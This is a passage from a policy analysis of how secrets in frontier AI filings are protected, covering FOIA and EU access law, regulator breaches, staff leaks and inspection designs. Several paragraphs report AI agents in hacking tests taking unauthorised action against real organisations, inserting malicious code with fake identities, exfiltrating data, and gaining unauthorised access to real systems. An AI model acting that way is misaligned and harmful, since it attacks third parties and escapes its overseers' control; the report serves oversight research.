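The national security claim is the hardest for an outsider to judge. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, but in August the White House official described the framework as unclassified. The 2009 executive order on classification allows officials to classify a document after someone requests it if a senior official takes part in or directs the decision and considers each document individually. The government might also argue that the framework reveals parts of the classified benchmarking process. That would justify removing those parts, but it would justify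 withholding all seven pages only if little else made sense without them. Judges seldom overrule the executive on classification, so the national security claim may still be the government's best argument.

Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold information that another statute protects. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields technical information that companies share with it about cyber threats and defences. A framework that officials wrote and showed to companies does not obviously fit that description. The trusted-partner messages fit slightly better because companies supplied some of the underlying information, but a list of customers is not ordinarily information about a cyber threat.

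Exemption 5 generally protects advice and drafts that precede a decision. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that it does not protect the rules an agency has adopted, because the public is entitled to know an agency's working law. The White House described the framework as complete. The exemption also covers only documents within or between agencies, and officials had reviewed the framework with companies that had their own interests in its requirements.

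The government can partly answer this with the President's privilege for communications with advisers, which can cover final documents. It lost a similar argument in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), where a judge criticised the idea of governing by secret law and ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had distributed widely within the government. That was a trial court's decision, so it does not bind the judge in this case. Exemption 5 fits the May draft of the executive order much better, as the draft includes discussion with government lawyers about legal authority.

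The 28 trusted-partner messages are the only records for which the government claimed a company secret. The government says the names in them come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted. A rival could use such a list to approach a developer's best customers. But each message also records the government's decision to clear particular organisations, and that decision is not the developer's information. If a hospital chain had publicly announced its early access, its name would also no longer be confidential.

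A judge might also ask whether the names are "commercial". In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), a case about the suppliers of execution drugs, the appeals court in Washington held that a company's name does not become commercial information merely because publishing it could hurt the company's business. A developer would reply, rightly it seems, that a customer list is more plainly commercial than a single supplier's name. Even so, the government could probably release the dates of its decisions, the number of partners and any criteria it applied without identifying a customer.

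Part of the framework can reasonably stay secret, because a description of where the government stores unreleased models and who can open them would help someone trying to steal one. But the framework also contains, or should contain, the confidentiality terms that protect developers, and a company outside the August meeting cannot read those terms before deciding whether to hand over a model. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the text, arguing that secrecy favours the largest labs. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still listed among the unanswered questions which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

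### Confidentiality in testing agreements and federal bills

Executive Order 14409 requires the government's access to be subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, it leaves the details, including the safeguards for model weights and trade secrets, to be settled later. The order still helps developers show, under the *Argus Leader* test, that they supplied information under an assurance of privacy.

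The order is less useful if the government breaks its promise, because under its standard closing clause it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A developer whose secrets leaked would therefore need another basis for a claim, perhaps a signed contract or the takings cases discussed earlier. The framework may create a contract with companies that join, but only people who have read it would know.

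Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that had submitted models for voluntary testing through CAISI before the order. The government announced its 2024 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it called memoranda of understanding, but did not publish the texts. Exemption 4 should cover the information that developers supply under such deals, but it may not cover everything that government testers produce.

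Federal laboratories can offer stronger protection through a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract with its own secrecy rules. The laboratory may not disclose the partner's trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It can also protect results of the joint work for up to five years, provided they would have been confidential if the partner had supplied them. Five years is longer than most model test scores would keep their commercial value. CAISI could use such an agreement to keep an unreleased model's scores secret without having to argue that it "obtained" them from the developer.

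The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make testing mandatory and let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. None of the state laws discussed earlier requires developers to hand over as much. The bill provides for classified testing, so Exemption 1 could cover many of the results. Exemption 1 would be poorly suited to protecting a training method that is valuable to competitors but has no bearing on national security, but the department could withhold that method under Exemption 4.

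Congress can write a separate exemption for AI files if it wants more certainty. Under a 2009 amendment, a new secrecy statute counts under Exemption 3 only if it specifically cites that paragraph of FOIA. Without the citation, a developer's filings would generally depend on Exemption 4 and a promise of confidentiality, even if the statute has a general requirement that officials protect trade secrets.

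### Requests to the European Commission

In the EU, Regulation 1049/2001 gives citizens, residents and companies registered in a member state a right of access to documents held by the Commission, including those it received from others. A request can therefore cover a Model Report in the AI Office's files. As under FOIA, the applicant need not give a reason. Article 78 of the AI Act does not remove this right, and the EU courts generally try to apply access and confidentiality rules consistently with each other instead of letting one override the other.

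One of the regulation's two main groups of exceptions is absolute. If disclosure would undermine public security, for example, the Commission must refuse, however strong the public's interest in the document. A transcript in which a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen should fall under this exception.

Commercial interests belong to the other group, along with investigations and legal advice. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine one of these interests, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". Suppose a campaign group requests the Model Report on a chatbot it believes is dangerous. The AI Office would consult the developer unless the answer was obvious, and identify the passages whose release would harm the company. It would then have to weigh that harm against the public's need to know about a particular danger. If the need was greater,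 the Office should release even a commercially sensitive passage. Exemption 4 would never require an American agency to do this.

This exception helps requesters less often than its wording suggests. The EU courts expect them to show specifically why disclosure is needed, and a general appeal to transparency or safety is seldom enough. The group would do better to connect its request to a known incident and explain which test result would let people protect themselves, although it would have to do this without having read the report.

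Legislators could make the test easier to meet, as they have in environmental law. Another EU regulation presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information that relates to emissions into the environment, even where this would harm commercial interests. In *Hautala v EFSA* (2019), members of the European Parliament used this rule to challenge a refusal to release studies of whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer, and the EU's General Court annulled the refusal. The AI Act has no similar presumption for safety test results.

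The Commission should reply within 15 working days, and it can extend that deadline once by the same period. An applicant who is refused can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman is cheaper but cannot order disclosure.

The Commission can refuse some requests without examining each document. The courts have accepted a general presumption that disclosing files from competition, merger and state-aid cases would cause harm. The Commission will probably seek the same presumption for its investigations under the AI Act, which resemble competition cases. The argument for it is weaker for a Model Report, which a developer submits as a routine part of putting a product on the market.

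*PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020) concerned similar information. PTC had submitted a clinical study report to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to obtain approval for a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. When another drug company asked for the report, the agency decided to release most of it, redacting details such as batch numbers and laboratory methods. PTC sued to keep the whole report secret.

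The Court of Justice rejected PTC's argument that the agency should have presumed the entire report to be confidential. An authority may use a presumption of confidentiality where one applies, but it can choose to examine the document instead. A company that objects to release must identify the passages at risk and explain specifically how releasing them would harm it. PTC had relied too heavily on the argument that a rival could benefit from the report as a whole.

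A frontier developer in PTC's position would need to prepare the same kind of evidence. A general claim that its evaluation chapter is valuable to competitors would probably fail. The developer would have a much better chance if it explained, for example, that the third paragraph reveals an unpublished way of training a model to use laboratory software, and named the type of competitor that could copy it within months.

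A company that loses in court may still keep its secret for years while the case runs. In late 2015 the agency decided to release PTC's report, but the court suspended the release while the case continued, and the final judgment came in January 2020. After four years, most details of a frontier model's training would be worth little to a rival, but a safety warning about the model would also be of little use to the public.

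### Sending the disputed secret to an authority

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice took a different approach to a dispute in which one side could not see the evidence. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer used the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to ask how the system had reached its result. Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the answer was a trade secret.

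The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. A complex formula would not be enough. If the company believed part of the explanation was a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much the customer could see. Austria could not decide the outcome in advance with a law that normally excluded access to trade secrets.

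The ruling concerns people's rights over their own data, so a campaign group cannot use it to obtain a Model Report. But the procedure would suit disputes over redactions well, because the customer did not have to prove that information they had never seen was harmless, and the company could argue for withholding it without revealing it to the customer.

The legal scholars Margoni and King have proposed trade secrecy supervised by an authority. Applied to frontier AI, this would mean that a public body, instead of the developer alone, decided whether a claim of secrecy was justified. That would address the main weakness of the American state laws, which leave the decision mostly to the developer. It could also help members of the public, because officials applying FOIA and Regulation 1049/2001 generally test a claim of secrecy only after someone requests the document, and people may not know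 that it exists.

American chemical law already works somewhat like this. Since 2016, companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims when they submit information under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The Environmental Protection Agency must review nearly all claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others, normally within 90 days. Most information stays protected for ten years unless the company justifies the claim again. For an AI model, one or two years would make more sense for test scores, while details of how the developer secures its weights might need to stay confidential for as long as it uses the same defences.

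The workload from AI developers' secrecy claims would depend mostly on how closely officials examined each one. If ten developers each filed two reports a year, with 100 secrecy claims in each, officials would have 2,000 claims a year to review. At an hour each, that would take little more than one full-time official. At a full day each, it would take about nine, a quarter as many as work in the AI Office's evaluation unit. Reviewing a random quarter of the claims would reduce that to two or three, and developers would still not know in advance which claims officials would check.

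The authority would find it harder to recruit people who can judge the claims than to pay them. An official has to determine whether other developers already know a training method, and even a specialist may not be able to tell if every company keeps its methods secret. The authority could ask a rival's engineers, but that would reveal the secret to a competitor. It would probably have to rely on former employees of AI companies, some of whom would later want to return to the industry.

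The White House dispute suggests another limit. An authority can plausibly decide between a company that wants secrecy and a public that wants information, but less plausibly when it also wants to hide its own decisions. The trusted-partner messages contain both a developer's customer list and the government's choice of who gets early access to a powerful model. An official who withheld them to protect the developer would also spare the government from defending that choice. A supervised system would therefore still need to allow appeals to a judge who could read the full document.

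Both that judge and the authority that considers the dispute first would need to see the disputed secrets. If officials kept copies of every passage that developers had redacted, the collection would be worth stealing. They could avoid much of this risk by reading disputed passages on the developer's premises, or by deleting their copies as soon as the appeal deadline passed.

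## How regulators lose secrets: intrusion, error, insiders and sharing

A regulator can lose a secret without deciding to release it. Hackers break into its systems, staff publish files by mistake or take what they know to a new employer, and other bodies lose the copies it has sent them.

AI authorities are tempting targets because they hold several competitors' plans in one place. A spy inside the AI Office could compare Model Reports from several leading companies, which all cover the same topics and include each company's plans for its model. A spy inside a single developer could not make that comparison, because no developer knows that much about its rivals.

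### Break-ins at older regulators

The most useful precedents come from regulators of securities, medicines, chemicals and banks, which also hold many companies' secrets.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs EDGAR, the system through which public companies file their accounts. The SEC (2019) alleges that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got past EDGAR's login controls in 2016, copied earnings results that companies had not yet announced, and passed them to traders. The traders allegedly made at least $4.1 million by trading ahead of at least 157 announcements between May and October that year.

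The results were in test files, which companies could send in advance to check that EDGAR would process the real filing. Some companies put real figures in them. An AI authority could have the same problem if developers try out draft submissions on its online portal.

In *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action*, Clayton (2019) said he learned of the intrusion in August 2017, shortly after becoming SEC chairman. The agency disclosed it the next month, when it realised that someone might have traded on the data, according to Fortune (2019). Prosecutors charged Ieremenko and another Ukrainian, and in April 2020 the SEC settled with two of the nine defendants in its own case, according to the law firm Willkie (2020). Traders could similarly exploit a filing about an unreleased model by trading shares in the developer, its suppliers or its rivals before the launch.

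The European Medicines Agency (EMA) disclosed in December 2020 that hackers had broken into its systems while it was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. They accessed some documents belonging to other organisations, which EMA then had to notify. *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) names Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna among the companies affected. By mid-January, some of the material was online, including internal emails about the vaccine evaluations. EMA said the hackers had altered some of the emails in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines.

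An AI authority could find this kind of tampering very hard to answer. Suppose a thief posts fifty genuine emails about a new model and one altered so that an official appears to ignore a failed safety test. The authority could most easily disprove the fake by publishing the original, but the original might contain a developer's trade secrets.

From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to a system in which chemical plants described their hazards and defences to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. In a letter that June, CISA (2024) told the companies that it had found no evidence that data had left the system, but the intruder might have seen plants' security plans, assessments of their weaknesses and information about their staff. CISA took two systems offline in response, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*.

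These plans are the closest precedent for the part of a Model Report that describes how a developer guards its model weights. CISA's chemical-security programme expired in July 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft*, but CISA still held the files when the intruder got in six months later.

The longest of these intrusions was at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,000 American banks. Banking Dive cites a Bloomberg report that hackers had access to more than 100 of the agency's email accounts and about 150,000 emails between May 2023 and February 2025. They used an account with administrator privileges to open other people's mailboxes. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that Microsoft had spotted the unusual activity and alerted the agency.

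The emails included highly sensitive information on banks' financial condition, according to the OCC's notice to Congress (OCC, 2025). Rodney Hood, the agency's acting head, admitted to "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and BNY then reportedly paused some electronic sharing. Citi did not, reportedly because it had not been emailing its most sensitive material. Advisers quoted by S&P Global (2025) mentioned paper and flash drives as less efficient alternatives. Banks must eventually give their examiners what they need, even if they distrust the agency's security. But a developer that voluntarily lets a government institute test its models could stop, so a single breach could deprive the institute of most of its knowledge of unreleased models.

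The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, had a breach in March 2026. Criminals obtained a key to one of its cloud accounts through a compromised security-scanning tool, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. They took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, which an extortion gang posted online on 28 March. The account supported public websites, and the data confirmed so far consists largely of names, email addresses and automated messages. The Commission said its internal systems were unaffected, and CERT-EU does not list the AI Office among the victims.

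Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) mentions another incident, months earlier, that may have exposed some staff details. Such details could help a hacker work out which officials read developers' filings and target them.

### Incidents at AI institutes and suppliers

No theft of developers' confidential files from an AI authority, safety institute or independent evaluator appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of these bodies are no more than a few years old, and hackers had access to the OCC's email for 21 months before anyone stopped them.

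In the closest known case, the models under test caused the problem. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times, with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to get it approved. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network and stopped the runs within about an hour.

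Data left a government test system without permission, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time. AISI did not report losing any developer's files, and no agent tried to break into its other systems. But if the test system had held a developer's documents, an agent might have sent those out too.

Irregular, a private evaluator, had a related problem that summer. It builds fake networks where AI models can practise hacking safely, but some of those networks were connected to the real internet, according to *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026).

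The best example of rivals' secrets held in one place is a supplier, Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In April 2026 it confirmed a breach. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026) traces the breach to malicious code in a widely used piece of free software. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the data included customers' datasets and information about their secret projects.

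Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The three companies' training methods could be at risk even if none of them had made a mistake. Developers that file with the same regulator would be similarly exposed if the regulator were breached.

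### Accidental publication

Officials can also publish secrets by mistake, usually because they hid a passage instead of removing it. In 2007 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went to court to stop the supermarket chain Whole Foods from buying its rival Wild Oats. The FTC's lawyers filed a document with black boxes over the confidential passages, but the text was still in the file and anyone could copy it. Readers learned that Whole Foods planned to close at least 30 Wild Oats shops. The court replaced the file, but the Associated Press had already downloaded the original.

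The same thing can happen on paper. In 2023, during the FTC's case against Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, someone crossed out figures in an exhibit with a marker pen, but readers of the scanned copy could still see that two games from Sony, which was not a party to the case, had each cost more than $200 million to make. Three months later, the court's website briefly carried Microsoft's plans for unreleased Xbox consoles, apparently because Microsoft had supplied a file with confidential attachments.

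An AI authority could make such mistakes whenever it answers a records request, publishes a decision about a developer or releases a study comparing several models. One failed redaction in a comparative study could expose the secrets of every company in it. Officials who handle several companies' files could also send one developer's draft to another. Rivals could legally download everything the authority published and use software to check it for hidden text.

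These errors are among the easiest to prevent. Officials can create a new file that contains only the public text, and someone who did not prepare it can try to recover the redacted passages before publication. They can also show the developer the final version, since it will recognise its own secrets faster than anyone else. This would not have prevented the Xbox leak, which seems to have been the company's own mistake.

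### Staff who leak or change jobs

The accounting firm KPMG obtained secrets from both a former and a current employee of its regulator. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects auditors, and he brought confidential inspection material with him. An employee still at the board later leaked lists of the audits it planned to inspect, and KPMG staff reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty over the leaks and over cheating by its auditors in training exams.

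KPMG was more interested in what the inspectors would examine than in its competitors' secrets. A developer might similarly value an AI authority's test questions more than any rival's training method.

A regulator's own plans may also have weaker legal protection. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates were not "property" under the fraud laws. Courts later threw out convictions in the KPMG case because of that ruling. A developer's training method is the developer's property, so someone who stole it from a regulator could not rely on the same reasoning.

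People move frequently between AI companies and the bodies that oversee or advise on them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AISI, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law by Ziosi and colleagues, one writer has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. There is no suggestion that any of them leaked anything. Authorities need staff who understand frontier models, and most such people have worked at a developer or could get a job at one.

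An official who leaves an AI authority may be more useful to a developer than an engineer hired from a rival, because the engineer knows how one company works, while the official may know which of several companies' approaches worked best and which failed. Even without copying any files, the official could save new colleagues months of work by telling them that an idea is not worth trying, and it would be almost impossible to prove that the advice came from a confidential filing.

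Existing rules only partly restrict where officials can work after they leave. For two years after leaving, EU officials must tell their old institution about any new job. The institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if it relates to the official's last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests. American rules mainly restrict lobbying. For example, New York generally bars former officials from appearing before their old agency for two years, but a scientist could usually leave the agency and start work at a developer the next day.

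A cooling-off period, in which former officials may not work for a developer, would help because AI secrets lose value quickly. If, for illustration, a typical training secret lost half its value every six months, it would lose three-quarters of its value during a one-year break and about 94% during a two-year break. The authority would probably have to pay people during the break. For a specialist who had worked there for two years, a one-year paid break would raise the total salary cost by half.

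Such a break would also be much stricter than anything most developers can impose on their own staff. California voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer there can usually move directly from one developer to another. A cooling-off period is therefore hard to justify for everyone at an AI authority. It makes more sense for the few officials who read several companies' training plans, and six months might be enough for them.

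### How each new recipient adds to the risk

A regulator with excellent security can still lose control of a filing by sharing it with a recipient whose security is weaker. Meta similarly lost control of the weights of its first Llama model in 2023, when it gave them to approved researchers and someone posted them online within about a week.

Public bodies that receive a regulator's files can also have weak security. A developer's file could reach a court if the authority brings an enforcement case or someone sues for access to it. In August 2025 the US federal courts confirmed attacks on their electronic filing system, which holds sealed documents as well as public ones. The courts had already begun taking the most sensitive filings on paper or on secure devices after an earlier breach.

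Contractors count as recipients even if nobody formally sends them anything. Hackers allegedly linked to the Chinese government got into the US Treasury's systems through a contractor that provided remote technical support, according to American Banker's *OCC falls victim to major cybersecurity breach*.

The risk of losing a filing grows quickly with the number of recipients. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each recipient has a 2% chance of a breach every year, that any breach exposes the filing, and that breaches are independent across years and recipients. The chance that one recipient avoids a breach for five years is 0.98^5, or about 90%, which leaves about a 10% chance of losing the filing. With five recipients, the chance of avoiding any breach falls to 0.98^25, or about 60%, and the chance of losing the filing rises to about 40%.

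| Who holds the filing | How long each keeps it | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|---|
| One recipient, 2% yearly risk | 5 years | 10% |
| Five recipients, 2% yearly risk | 5 years | 40% |
| Five recipients, 2% yearly risk | 1 year | 10% |
| One recipient, 10% yearly risk | 5 years | 41% |
| Four recipients at 2% and one at 10% | 5 years | 61% |

Under these assumptions, one careless recipient is about as dangerous as five careful ones. Keeping the filing for one year instead of five reduces the risk as much as sharing it with one recipient instead of five. An official who must share a filing with four other agencies can therefore offset most of the added risk by ensuring that everyone deletes it promptly.

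This estimate assumes that every breach exposes the filing and that breaches at different agencies are independent. If only half of all breaches exposed the filing, the risk with five recipients would fall from 40% to 22%. Independence is also doubtful, because public bodies tend to buy from the same few suppliers and one criminal group can attack many targets. The group TeamPCP, for example, has been linked to the software tampering behind both the breach of the Commission's cloud account and the Mercor breach. If five agencies relied so heavily on one supplier that they were always breached together, the risk would be 10%, the same as for one agency. The real figure for five careful agencies should lie between 10% and 40%, though a popular supplier may attract more attacks.

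The calculation also treats every filing as equally worth stealing. A registration statement could go to fifty agencies without much harm.

### What espionage would gain from a regulator's copy

Opponents of disclosure laws, including the trade groups that fought SB 53, worry that filings would help foreign spies. Whether they are right depends on how much a regulator's copy adds to what a capable spy service could already steal from the developer.

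An intelligence service that could break into the developer would probably have little reason to steal most regulatory filings. The developer holds the weights, the code, the training data and years of internal messages, whereas most filings only describe the model.

Some intelligence services could probably break into AI companies' systems. The research organisation RAND rates these companies' security on a five-level scale. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and Levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop the best-resourced governments. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic below Level 3.

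Foreign companies can also learn a lot without breaking into anything. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of distillation, collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation as a way to capture a model's reasoning as well as its outputs. The agencies called the practice "industrial-scale" theft of trade secrets, intended to save money and bring products to market faster, according to Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026).

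Distillation only works on models that outsiders can query, however, so a foreign rival could learn from a filing about an unreleased model what it cannot yet learn through distillation. A regulator's files would also be easier to use than a developer's, because a good risk summary gives the most important findings in a few pages, while a thief with millions of internal messages has to work out which ones matter. And only the regulator has comparable accounts from several companies.

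The regulator's copy adds more risk as developers' own security improves. Suppose a spy service has a 30% chance of stealing a secret from the developer over five years and, separately, a 10% chance of stealing it from the regulator. Its overall chance is 37%, so the regulator adds seven percentage points. If the developer cuts its own risk to 5%, the overall chance falls to 14.5%, but the regulator now adds 9.5 points. The espionage argument is therefore fairly weak while developers' defences are poor, but would become stronger if they reached RAND's higher levels and the agencies did not keep up.

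An American developer is unlikely to hack a domestic rival, but its staff would probably read that rival's leaked Model Report. A regulator's carelessness may therefore help domestic rivals more than it helps foreign intelligence services.

Developers are not obviously better than regulators at keeping secrets. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The public learned of it more than a year later from *The New York Times*. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files on the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

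Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice within five days in March 2026, both times through ordinary publishing errors like those at the FTC. The first error exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished items, according to a blog post by Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor. They included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, then an unreleased model. In the second, the company published source code for its coding tool, Claude Code.

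Comparing the number of known incidents would be unfair to regulators, because they have to disclose more of theirs. American agencies must report major incidents to Congress, while a developer that discovers the theft of a training method can usually stay silent. The comparison would also be unfair to developers, who have far more to steal and more people trying to steal it. The public record doesn't show that secrets are safer with developers than with regulators. But giving a regulator a second copy always adds some risk, even if the regulator is more careful than the developer.

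### Safeguards for an AI authority

An authority can protect itself most reliably by collecting less. Hackers could not have traded on EDGAR's test files if companies had filled them with dummy figures. An AI authority could refuse drafts, ask for test results without the transcripts behind them, and read the most dangerous material at the developer's site. It should not take this too far, because a summary with every sensitive detail removed may not help officials judge a risk.

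Rules like California's, which limit filings to officials who need to know, work only if the computer system enforces them. The OCC presumably never intended one account to have access to so many mailboxes. An AI authority could encrypt each developer's files with a separate key and require two people to approve access to more than one company's files. It should also keep filings out of email, because each forwarded message creates another copy.

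Separate networks limit the damage when other defences fail. The Commission lost data from its public websites in March 2026, but the thieves did not reach its internal systems. An AI authority could go further and store filings on computers with no internet connection. Officials would then have to go to a particular room to read the filings, which would be inconvenient in a busy office but manageable in one that receives a few dozen sensitive documents a year. The computers that run tests on AI models should be on a separate network from the filings, given what happened at AISI.

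Deletion takes little effort but is often neglected, as the chemical-security files showed. Officials cannot always delete a filing, since public-records rules usually set minimum retention periods and the filing may later become evidence. The authority could instead return the document, require the developer to keep it, and retain only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. If a dispute arose years later, the developer would produce the document and officials could use the fingerprint to check that it was the original. The authority would have to trust the developer not to lose the document, or set a penalty to deter it from doing so.

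Security clearances involve checks on a person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. They make it harder for a spy to join the authority, but they do not stop a trusted official from later deciding to leak. Jack Teixeira had a top-secret clearance when he posted American military secrets on a chat site in 2022 and 2023. Clearances can also take months and often exclude foreign nationals, who make up a large share of AI researchers. A small office might reasonably require them only for staff who read transcripts of weapons-related tests or descriptions of how developers protect their weights.

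The OCC has since strengthened its defences. It now has round-the-clock monitoring, detailed logs of network activity and three outside security firms on hand, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). The agency employs about 2,000 bank examiners, so it can spread the cost widely. New York's tiny AI office will have to rely on the Department of Financial Services for most of its security. Before the office accepts its first internal-use risk summary, it should find out who at the department can open its files.

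## Inspecting a model without taking its secrets away

To avoid holding confidential documents that it could leak, an authority can read them at the developer's office, test the model over a connection the developer controls, or rely on an outside evaluator who has seen the evidence. Each approach creates fewer copies but leaves some things that nobody outside the company can check.

| Design | What the inspector sees | What leaves the developer | Who approves publication | What the inspector cannot check |
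|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room or on-site inspection | Files and systems that the developer produces | Notes, if the rules allow them | Usually the authority, within its secrecy rules | Whether the developer produced everything |
| Restricted interface | The model's answers | Questions, answers and scores | Depends on the agreement; the developer often reviews the text | How the developer trained the model, and whether the public will get the same version |
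| Embedded evaluator | Internal tools, data and conversations | A report, and whatever the evaluator remembers | The evaluator, subject to redactions by the developer | Anything that staff neither record nor mention |
| Conclusion without the evidence | Often the developer's unredacted report | A reasoned judgement | Depends on the agreement; the developer may have a veto | Facts that the developer missed or left out |

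### Reading rooms and on-site inspection

American courts use reading rooms when companies in patent disputes have to show each other their source code. Under the model protective order of the federal court in Northern California, the other side's experts read the code on a secured computer with no internet connection. They may not copy it, but they can ask for paper copies of the limited parts they need. People who have seen the most sensitive technical material may not help draft patents in the same field until two years after the case ends, because they would still remember what they read.

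An AI authority could use a similar room for a developer's unredacted framework, its training plans or its transcripts of weapons tests. Officials would read these documents, record whether they support the developer's claims, and leave them in the room. This works for a report of a few hundred pages, but much less well for millions of transcripts, because officials would have to search them with the developer's own software.

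Officials who are not allowed to take notes will struggle to defend a decision in court a year later, but notes that copy out whole paragraphs are another document to protect. A sensible compromise would let the developer check the notes for trade secrets but not remove criticism.

Reading a file on site, without taking a copy, can also keep it from being subject to public-records requests. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that a private research group's data were not agency records, even though the government had funded the research and had a right to obtain the data. A court would probably rule the same way on a developer's file that federal officials had read but never obtained, though FOIA would still apply to the officials' notes.

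Inspectors may also examine code that differs from the code in use. From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined the source code of equipment it sold to British phone companies. In 2018 the centre's oversight board, led by the government's cybersecurity agency, said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had examined was the code running in British networks.

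An inspector could read a risk assessment that the developer's engineers do not follow. Even if officials kept a digital fingerprint of each file they were shown, they would not know whether the developer had withheld another.

None of the three state laws expressly gives officials a right to read files at a developer's office. Illinois comes closest with its private auditors, who may have to work on the premises without taking notes.

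### Testing through a restricted interface

When evaluators test a model through an interface, the weights stay on the developer's computers and the evaluators receive only the model's answers. They know little about the model's training beyond what the developer tells them.

Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had this kind of access for ten business days and tested the model on five tasks. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text for the system card. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own risk thresholds, and it did not assess the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model pursues the aims its developer intends.

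Evaluators can fill some of these gaps by asking the developer questions. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR used an "assurance checklist" covering facts about the model that METR could not test. METR's Lucas Sato later said that the public version of the evaluation omitted details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said these omissions had not affected METR's conclusions. He also thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a document that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". A regulator deciding whether a company had broken the law would need a more robust assessment.

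An evaluator who tests a model through an interface cannot easily confirm that the public will get the same model. The evaluator can repeat some of the tests after release, but the developer may have had good reasons to keep training the model in the meantime, and small differences in scores could be due to chance.

Short tests also tend to miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests, which found three incidents in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. If each incident took up one transcript, the rate was about one in 47,000, and an evaluator who ran 1,000 similar tests would have had about a 2% chance of seeing at least one. The developer's own logs are a much better place to look for such behaviour.

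The developer can also decline testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute in September 2026. This raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's, so they can examine logs, training data and internal discussions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this arrangement in a September 2026 essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models.

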